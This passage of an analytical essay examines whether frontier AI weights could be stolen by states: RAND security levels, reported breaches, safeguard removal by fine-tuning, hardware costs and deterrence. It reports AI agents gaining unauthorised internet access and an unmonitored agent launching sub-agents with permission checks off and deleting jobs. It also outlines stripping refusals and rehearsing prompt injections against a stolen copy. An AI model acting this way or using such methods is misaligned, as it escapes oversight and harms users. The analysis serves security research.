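More recent judgements use RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. The Financial Times gave a less favourable account of two of them on December 4, 2026, summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. According to the story, security reviews warned of catastrophic misuse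 if someone stole the companies' most advanced models.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies. She said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what they needed against a state as capable as China. She wanted the US government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their statements about the dangers of AI, and that the government should require them to do more.

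Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments. It said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is fair as far as the exact rating goes. Outsiders cannot see much of what separates one level from the next, such as how many people can read the weights or whether staff ignore the two-person rule when busy. An assessor without access might miss good defences and rate the company too low, or miss exceptions to the rules and rate it too high.

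But only a very large error would affect the argument about states. It is hard to believe that Anthropic had all of RAND's SL4 measures in place and still told the public in August that its security could not stop the most capable state attackers. The phrase "just below SL3" is also plausible for Anthropic, because its own policy excludes some of the insiders whom SL3 should stop. OpenAI's rating is harder to check, so it depends more on the two unnamed people and on Rosen.

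The rating is also disappointing because RAND estimated in 2024 that reaching SL3 would take about a year of determined work. More than two years later, two of the richest developers had apparently not quite reached it. Either they did not make the work a high enough priority, or it was harder than RAND expected. Both possibilities are discouraging for the prospects of reaching SL4 and SL5.

If the ratings are roughly right, neither company meets SL4, the lower of the two standards set out earlier, and a leading intelligence service could try to steal either company's weights as a routine operation.

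### Known breaches and what they reached

The known security failures at these companies fall well short of weight theft, but they do show how people have got in.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Internal messages are much less valuable than a finished model, but they can help someone plan a later theft by revealing who works on which systems and what frustrates them about the security rules. They may also contain research ideas, which RAND now thinks developers should protect in their own right.

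In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms got a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February risk assessment had not considered the platforms these contractors used as a possible source of danger, and The Next Web reports that an outside tip alerted the company. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and the model ran on it without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, and cancelling the key ended the access. Until then, someone who wanted the model's help with a single project would hardly have needed to steal the weights.

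In the third case, a friendly one, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI in September 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) puts their number at three. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.

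None of these people took any weights. Getting into a messaging system, a contractor platform or some part of a company's network is only an early step towards a theft, and the defences around the weights should be much stronger. The Hacktron case does not show that three people with a chatbot subscription could have copied OpenAI's best model.

Still, the three researchers and few contractors in these cases had far fewer resources than a standard state operation. If they can get through the outer defences, so can an intelligence service, and it can then spend months on the next layer. The Hacktron case also suggests that RAND's classes need updating. In 2024 RAND sorted attackers partly by how many skilled people they had, but AI models now do some of the work that used to require staff. The same tools help defenders find flaws first, but a defender has to fix a great many of them, while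 an attacker may need only a few.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft is worth

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the 2026 breaches described above did not change that. Someone might reasonably conclude that protection is better than the ratings suggest, because a state that wanted the weights and could steal them would surely have done so by now, and we would have heard about it.

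If a state had stolen a model's weights, the public might not have heard about it. The developer or a government would have to detect the theft, and someone would then have to disclose it. The thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing. A state can run the stolen model in its own closed facilities, where the developer sees no traffic. It also has good reason to keep quiet, because a developer that discovers the theft will close the route and might prevent the state from getting the next model. Even if the state's scientists or hackers suddenly become more productive, outsiders may not be able to tell whether they are using a stolen model, a good domestic one, or one trained on another model's outputs.

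The developer may not want to publicise a theft either, because the news could frighten customers and investors and help other attackers. An intelligence agency that discovered the theft by spying on the thief would want to protect its source. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed described similar secrecy about state attacks on other targets.

Anthropic's recent record gives some idea of how much a frontier developer can miss. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to an outside company's mistake in setting up its test environment, which gave the models internet access. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the models had unintended internet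 access 141,006 times in that evaluation. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not recording gave an AI agent an open-ended task. Old instructions caused the agent to launch further agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks switched off. Staff discovered this because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which a spy in the same position would have taken care not to do. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record with which to check.

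These failures concerned the monitoring of AI models, and Anthropic watches access to its weights more closely. It requires approvals and keeps central logs, and in 2024 it planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. A theft of several terabytes should also be easier to spot than a few odd actions by an agent. But a state service would be trying to hide from Anthropic's security team, which nobody involved in the two incidents was doing, and it might know in advance which systems the team was watching.

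We can roughly calculate how much the lack of reported thefts should lower our estimate of the chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model. Suppose, with invented figures, that we would otherwise put that chance at 30%, that developers or governments would detect half of such thefts, and that half of the detected thefts would become public. The public would then learn of a quarter of all such thefts, and hearing of none should lower our estimate to about 24%. If the public would learn of nine thefts in ten, hearing of none should lower it to about 4%.

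Nobody knows the true figures, but the first set seems closer to the truth for a theft that the state keeps secret, because skilled intruders can stay hidden for a long time and people rarely disclose state attacks. If so, the lack of public reports is only slight evidence that no such theft has happened.

The lack of any known theft is even weaker evidence that the defences work. If no state has stolen any weights, states may have tried and failed, but they may also have decided that a model its developer would replace within months was not worth a major operation, or found it cheaper to copy a model's abilities through its answers. Anthropic does not believe that the most capable states currently prioritise stealing its models. If that is why the weights are still safe, a government could put them at risk by changing its mind, even if the company's security stayed the same.

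The models most worth stealing, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out only in June 2026. We can learn little from a few months without a reported theft, because RAND expects such an operation to take a year, or several years if a state gives it top priority.

The silence is much better evidence against stolen weights having spread widely than against a single copy sitting in a government data centre. If someone had stolen a leading model and published the weights, or sold them widely to criminals, many people would have copies and some would talk about it. Developers could also test a suspicious model to see whether it behaved like their own. So stolen frontier weights are unlikely to be circulating already among the terrorists and small groups that access controls are best at stopping.

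## Working out what a state gains from stolen weights

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would have a working model without the checks the developer runs outside the model, and could probably run it on a handful of servers. A handful of servers is enough for some dangerous work, including hacking, but other work, such as automating AI research, takes far more computing power than most states have. The state would also lack much of the knowledge the developer used to build the model, so it would find it harder to build a successor.

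### What happens to the safeguards

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point points out that nobody can take back an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The developer can't take back a stolen copy either, although only the thief has it. Research on open-weight models is therefore the best public evidence of what would happen to a stolen model's safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it works | In a stolen copy |
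|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer's account system | Gone at once |
| Classifiers that screen prompts and answers | Separate models on the developer's servers | Gone, unless the thief steals them too and chooses to run them |
| Monitoring of traffic | The developer's records | Gone at once |
| Stricter refusals for suspicious accounts | Partly in the weights, but the developer decides when to apply them | Never switched on |
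| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present at first, but removable by further training |
| Knowledge the developer kept out of training | Missing from the weights | Still missing until the thief supplies it |

GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, has several of these layers. OpenAI trained it to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users who look high-risk. That ability is in the weights, but OpenAI decides which users to flag, and a state running its own copy would not flag its own users.

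The stolen model would still have its ordinary refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure resistance to people who can only send the model text. A thief can also change the weights, and trained refusals hold up badly against that. *TamperBench*, a 2026 project that measures how well safeguards withstand such changes, reviews earlier studies and finds that training on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress a model's refusals, and that even harmless further training can weaken them.

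Removing a stolen model's refusals would cost a government very little. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 experiment by Yong and colleagues on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About $500 of further training cut its refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. The altered model may still have given wrong answers to requests it accepted, but a state could afford to repeat the process many times and keep the best result.

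*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve a model's refusals even when some of the new training examples are harmful. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it would not restrain a thief, who would use a different method.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is more promising. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Anyone who wants that model to hack well has to train it to do so, which takes data and expertise. The protection is incomplete, because Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills and much of hacking builds on those. A developer also cannot use this approach if its customers want the dangerous skill, as the software defenders who use Mythos 5 do.

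### The cost of running a copy

To run a model at a useful speed, a thief has to hold all its weights in the fast memory of AI chips. A very large model doesn't fit on one chip, so software divides it among many and passes intermediate results between them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, and Anthropic describes its own weights as several terabytes. For a worked example, assume a stolen model with 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each:

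- The weights take up 3 terabytes.
- The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Allowing 30% extra brings the total to 3.9 terabytes.
- An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 49 of them.
- Servers usually hold eight such chips. Seven servers, with 56 chips, would be enough.

At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.7 million. RAND assumes a budget of $10 million for a standard state operation, so the hardware could easily cost less than the theft. Export controls might make the chips harder to get, but a government needs only a few dozen. One copy of the model can also serve many users at once, because the chips process requests in batches.

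The thief would need software to run the model. The state could steal this software along with the weights or reconstruct it, since the sizes and names of the blocks of numbers in the weights file reveal much of the model's design. Software written for one company's chips may need a lot of work before it runs well on another's. Engineers who have served models of similar size could do this work, and China has such engineers, since the Chinese company Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. A state with no AI industry would have more trouble and might have to hire people from abroad.

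A thief who copied encrypted weights without the keys could not run the model. If the weights were usable, the cost of running one copy would be unlikely to stop a state capable of stealing them.

### Hacking with a single copy

Some projects need only a modest number of long runs. Hacking is the best-measured example. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, describes how OpenAI's models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks.

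The institute put weak points in its earlier ranges for models to find, but none in Zero Energy, which follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months, the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

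GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

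The result is a much better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could do, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, as a thief would. The task was also easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during those 15 hours.

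The 12 successes were also against the same network, so they are good evidence that the model is reliable there but weaker evidence of how it would do against others. GPT-6 Astra still failed at most of a broader set of problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 hard challenges involving real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even so, a thousand runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, a small part of the budget for a standard state operation. The $168 is an estimate for using OpenAI's service. A thief's costs would differ, but they would have to be many times higher to be a serious obstacle. If one copy could handle 50 runs at once without slowing down, it could finish a thousand in about 13 days.

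The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

The leading intelligence services already employ people who can do these things. A stolen model would mainly let them attack more targets at once, including targets that weren't worth an expert's time before. A country with few skilled hackers would gain more but would also find the theft harder. At developers' reported level of security, less capable services might still succeed, so this trade-off is less reassuring than it would be if developers were well protected.

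A state could also use its new hacking tool on the developer it stole from. The next model would then need stronger protection than the last one, even if the state's staff had not become more skilled.

A single copy would probably also be enough to advise a weapons programme, since the scientists would ask questions over months and do most of the work in a laboratory. Whether a government would want to use a model for mass harm is a separate question.

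### The encryption warning

A stolen model may also have abilities that the public, and perhaps the thief, don't know about. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that frontier AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use (NSA, 2026). It did not name the companies or the systems.

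The agency and two other US government bodies also issued a joint statement. It said that advanced AI models had solved open mathematical problems with implications for cryptography, according to *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026). But the statement also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

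A state that stole the right model might be able to repeat the discoveries. The warning would help, because the state now knows there is something to find. It would not need the model afterwards, since its mathematicians could turn a new method into ordinary software.

Switching to better encryption would not remove all the benefit. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption cannot protect the copies they already have. Some devices also use cryptography to check that their built-in software is genuine, and their owners may have to replace the hardware to fix a weakness in that check.

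We don't know how much a thief would gain. The companies may have used unreleased models, or so much computing power that few others could repeat the work. The weaknesses may also be too slight for anyone to exploit. But the case shows why it is hard to put an upper limit on the value of stolen weights. The developers learned what their models could do in this area only after building them, and a thief could make the next such discovery without telling anyone.

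### Research that needs a fleet

Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for automated AI research, which needs much more hardware. If a state wanted 10,000 AI researchers working around the clock, and each copy of the model in the earlier example could do the work of 50, it would need 200 copies, which would run on 11,200 H100 chips. It would also need computing power for the researchers' experiments, many of which involve training new models.

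China is the obvious candidate for this kind of project, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the size of one of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the buildings and worked out how much heat the units could remove. From this they estimated that the AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

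Epoch concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating at Horinger in November 2026, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

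By these figures, the 10,000 AI researchers would use about 14% of Horinger's computing power, leaving the equivalent of about 70,000 H100s for experiments. At Colossus 2, they would use about 1% and leave the equivalent of more than 1.1 million. The thief would have equally good researchers but a sixteenth of the computing power for their experiments.

A government could use more than one site. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. At Epoch's rate of 0.76 H100s per chip, together they would have about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. China's total is higher because its companies also use Nvidia chips, but a government that took over so much hardware would have to shut down many of the services those companies run. The shortage is also likely to last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei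 to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

The lack of chips therefore makes it unlikely that China could overtake the leading American developers just by stealing one of their models. It offers less protection against catastrophic misuse, because a state can build something dangerous without leading the world in AI. Automated research at a sixteenth of the leader's scale might still be much faster than the state's scientists could manage alone. A stolen model would be much less useful for this purpose to states without anything like Horinger, though they could still use it to hack.

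### What the weights leave out

A state that steals the weights can use the model, train it further or use its answers to train a smaller one. But it couldn't repeat the original training from the weights alone. It would lack most of the training data, since models memorise only parts of it, as well as the software that coordinates training across thousands of chips and the experience of staff who know which ideas have already failed.

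Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They cite evidence that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power to get the same result. A state short of chips could badly need the methods it lacks.

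Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it. This is one reason they tell developers to secure the weights first and then add further protection for insights. The stolen model could also help the state replace the innovations that the weights don't reveal, for example by writing training software or suggesting experiments.

A state might steal the insights as well. Egress limits work on weights because the files are large, but an important insight may fit into a short conversation or a photograph of a screen. Insights are also spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

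Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of obtaining an AI developer's secret methods. The experts they consulted thought that spying through people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can give away a method by accident at a conference or a party. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing projects so that few people know all the parts. At the two highest levels of protection, this could involve isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel, which would interfere with their work more than guarding a file of weights does.

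A developer might therefore protect its weights better than its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 for weights and only level 2 for insights if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights. A service that could get through level 4 would have little trouble with level 2. It would still have to piece together insights from many sources, and some skills are hard to pass on without the people who have them. But we shouldn't count on missing knowledge to keep a capable state from building on a stolen model for long.

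### Studying the copy to attack the original

A state could also use its copy to find weaknesses in the model everyone else uses. Someone trying to jailbreak a hosted model has to make every attempt under the developer's monitoring and may lose their account. A state with its own copy can make as many attempts as its chips allow without anyone noticing. It can also see how different inputs affect the model's internal calculations.

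Many jailbreaks that worked on the stolen copy would also work on the hosted model, because the weights are the same. They would still have to get past the developer's classifiers, which the thief might not have. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier tests, but it can't check for ones that a foreign intelligence service has found and kept secret.

Organisations that rely on the model could be in more danger than its developer. If a company uses the model to look for flaws in new code, a state with the same model can find out which kinds of flaw it tends to miss. If an AI agent reads a ministry's email, the state can practise writing messages that trick the agent into passing on confidential information. Each attack might need only one attempt against the real target, so the defenders would have little warning.

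A government whose own model is at least as capable as the stolen one would gain little new ability from the theft, but it would still learn how its rivals' systems fail. This knowledge becomes more useful as companies and governments use the stolen model more widely.

Organisations can reduce the danger by having a different model or a person check important decisions. A developer that knew about the theft could retrain the model or replace it sooner. The weaknesses the thief had found would be much less useful once customers moved to a successor, though a successor trained on similar data with similar methods might share some of them.

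## Deciding whether states are the actors that access controls exclude

Someone defending the tractability claim could accept that a state can steal and run a model, but reply that developers built access controls to keep dangerous models away from novices, criminals and terrorists rather than from states. On this view, a state that can steal weights already employs weapons scientists and hackers, so it gains less from a model. The state also has territory and an economy that other states can threaten, which gives it reasons for restraint that a terrorist cell lacks.

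Anthropic's reasoning supports much of this. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that such models could greatly increase the number of people able to do that kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Few governments could steal a model, but many millions of people have a science degree, and even a tiny fraction of them could pose a serious threat if they wanted to commit a massacre.

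Anthropic used the same argument in May 2025 when it excluded more insiders from its security standard. The danger it was concerned about depended on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. A state that keeps its stolen copy secret adds only one organisation to those with unfiltered access, while a jailbreak that works on every request and circulates online could give that access to anyone with an account.

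### Whose uplift researchers have measured

Uplift is how much a model adds to what an actor could already do. The reply assumes that novices can get more uplift than states, but the best public experiment covers only novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, as a stolen copy would.

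The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was whether participants completed three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

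AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had more success at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and succeeded about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a modest benefit likely and a very large one unlikely. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year out of date, and Anthropic now believes that Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic training.

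The trial gives some reason to think that experts could get more out of a model than novices do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice may not notice. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can recognise bad answers and ask better questions. A state's scientists would have this advantage, though they would also need less help.

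We don't know which effect is larger. There appears to be no comparable public trial with a state's weapons scientists, and a government that ran one would have good reason to keep the results secret. Even for ordinary participants, Hong and colleagues found that earlier hands-on studies were rare and tended to be short or involve ten people or fewer.

The nearest substitute is a developer's own testing. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the highly specialised experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, says this conclusion depends mostly on tests involving people. Those tests may have used fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, so they are weak evidence that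 states would gain little.

There is direct evidence that states find models useful for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that public reporting links to Russian espionage. The operator used Claude throughout its campaigns against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it was no longer detected. Evidently, a state service that could already write its own malware still found Claude useful.

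A group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic banned accounts associated with this group and also disrupted the Russian operation. So in practice access controls are also used to exclude state hackers, at least when the developer can recognise them.

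### The threshold that named states

Anthropic once planned to keep some capabilities from states. Version 2.1 of its policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model might help them design novel weapons, greatly speed up existing work or remove technical barriers. Anthropic expected it to need ASL-4, the level above its current safeguards, and described ASL-4 security as protecting against theft by state-level adversaries.

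TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported the same plan when Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company judged itself still vulnerable to states but aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4. The reply therefore describes only the first half of the plan, which deals with novices and criminals, and omits the later defences against states.

The threshold has since changed a good deal.

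| Policy version | Whom the model would help | Weapons | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | ASL-4 safeguards, with details to follow |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Chemical and biological, with potential harm far beyond COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
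| 3.4, July 2026 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Chemical and biological, with potential harm at least comparable to COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |

Anthropic dropped the reference to state programmes in the February 2026 rewrite. It said the current wording, introduced that May, would better track the threat it was concerned about. The wording's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. A small country's weapons programme or a rich terrorist group could fit this description.

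A major power's programme fits less well, because it may already employ some of the specialists the model would replace. Anthropic thinks there might be hundreds of them in the world. A model could greatly speed up their work without reaching the current threshold, although that speedup would have counted under the 2025 version.

The measures that follow from reaching the threshold are also weaker against states. Anthropic's own plan is to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. Those protections exclude states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic could now reach a threshold it originally wrote with state programmes in mind, follow its plan, and still have no commitment to stop a state from taking the weights.

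### What Anthropic says it fears most

Anthropic still worries about states despite this change. In July 2026, amid reports that some US officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also set out two dangers that a ban would not address.

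His main fear is that authoritarian governments, of which China is the most capable, will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks, along with serious alignment problems. He thinks whether a model is open is irrelevant to the first danger, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and its security ministry.

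Using AI for repression or conquest is a deliberate harm, so it counts as misuse. But American companies' identity checks and filters don't apply to a model that China trains for itself. Amodei wants to address this danger mainly by keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. He also supports mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, chiefly for the second danger.

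Amodei was writing about governments that build strong models. Theft could help a government get around the same chip limits, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The reply is therefore right about the safeguards Anthropic has now but wrong about the tractability claim, which concerns catastrophic misuse by anyone. A defender can restrict that claim to misuse by people outside government, so that a state that keeps its stolen copy to itself is not a counterexample. But the restricted claim leaves out the misuse that the head of a leading developer fears most, so it cannot by itself support the conclusion that misuse as a whole is easier to manage than misalignment.

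### What theft would add for different states

The defender could still argue that access controls don't need to exclude states because deterrence restrains them. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. It works best when the victim can tell who attacked, the attacker has a lot to lose, and the threat is believable. States differ in how well they meet these conditions and in what they would gain from a stolen model.

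| Kind of state | What theft would add | Most plausible catastrophe | Does deterrence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has frontier developers of its own, such as China | A few months' progress, and knowledge of a rival's systems | Lasting military superiority, or a seizure of power | Strongly to open attack, hardly at all to events at home |
| Strong hackers but a weaker AI industry, such as Russia | Abilities it could not soon build itself | Attacks on infrastructure | Partly, but weakly below the level of war |
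| Hackers who also seek money, such as North Korea | The same abilities, and something to sell | Attacks that spread out of control, or sale of the model | Least reliably |

China already has capable models, so a stolen one would add the least to its everyday abilities. It could still matter in a close military competition, especially if it could speed up AI research. Fear of retaliation strongly discourages China from attacking the United States openly, but it does much less to prevent a gradual gain in power, because there may be no single act that justifies retaliating.

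Foreign governments are also unlikely to go to war over how another government treats its own citizens, so deterrence offers almost no protection against repression. But repression may not require the best model. Anthropic's September report describes surveillance systems that customers built to identify and monitor dissidents, none of which used the company's strongest models. Stealing a better model would do little to help a state that already has good AI repress its citizens.

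The risk that a stolen model helps someone seize power is harder to dismiss. A leader planning a coup usually needs thousands of officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A sufficiently capable model could do part of their work. A stolen copy would suit a small faction, which could run it without any company or parliament watching. The threat of retaliation from abroad would do little to deter the faction.

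Russia would gain more new ability than China, particularly for hacking targets such as power grids and hospitals. States often break into such systems without damaging them, partly because damage could start a war. But they have also carried out destructive attacks, hoping the response would be limited. NotPetya, described below, is a likely example. Deterrence seems to limit how severe such attacks are, but an attack that spreads by itself can do more damage than the attackers intended.

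North Korea could earn back what it spends on stealing a model. The Lazarus Group, hackers who allegedly work for its government, are suspected of an extortion campaign that hit hundreds of thousands of computers, and a stolen model could make North Korea's hackers more productive. The country already faces heavy sanctions and has less trade to lose than China or Russia, so further economic punishment is less of a threat. It would also have more reason than either of them to sell access to strangers.

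For all three kinds of state, the argument from restraint is strongest in the case of pandemic weapons. A contagious disease would probably spread back to the country that released it. A government might try to vaccinate its own population beforehand, but that would be slow and hard to hide. This restraint doesn't depend on anyone tracing the attack, which matters because a released virus might look like a natural outbreak. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

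Governments can still want such weapons without planning to use them first. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned them, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, and an accident could be far worse if a stolen model made it easier to develop more contagious agents. Amodei worries that attackers will have a large advantage in biology, because defending against a new pandemic agent would take years even in the best case.

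Restraint therefore makes a state unlikely to start a pandemic deliberately, and gives some protection against the worst attacks on infrastructure. It does little to prevent accidents, seizures of power or a gradual shift in military strength. It also applies only to what the state does with its own copy of the weights.

### How a stolen model could reach everyone else

A stolen model could spread from the state that took it to the people access controls were meant to exclude. A state's hacking tools have spread in a similar way.

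In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released a set that included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers over a network. The NSA had known about the flaw for several years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the release, but many computer owners had not installed it, and the leaked tools infected more than 200,000 systems within two weeks.

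WannaCry followed on May 12, four weeks after the release. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. It infected more than 300,000 computers and caused losses of up to $4 billion. The suspected attacker was the Lazarus Group. On June 27, NotPetya used the same exploit in an attack on Ukrainian ministries, banks and metro systems that spread to many other countries. Ukrainian authorities and the CIA blamed Russia.

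The leak shows that even a leading intelligence service can lose control of tools it wants to keep. A government that had stolen a model would face the same danger from rival services and its own staff. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. One suspect was a former NSA contractor accused of taking about 50 terabytes of data, enough for 16 copies of the 3-terabyte model in the earlier example. He went to prison for retaining secret material, but it is unclear whether the Shadow Brokers' tools came from him.

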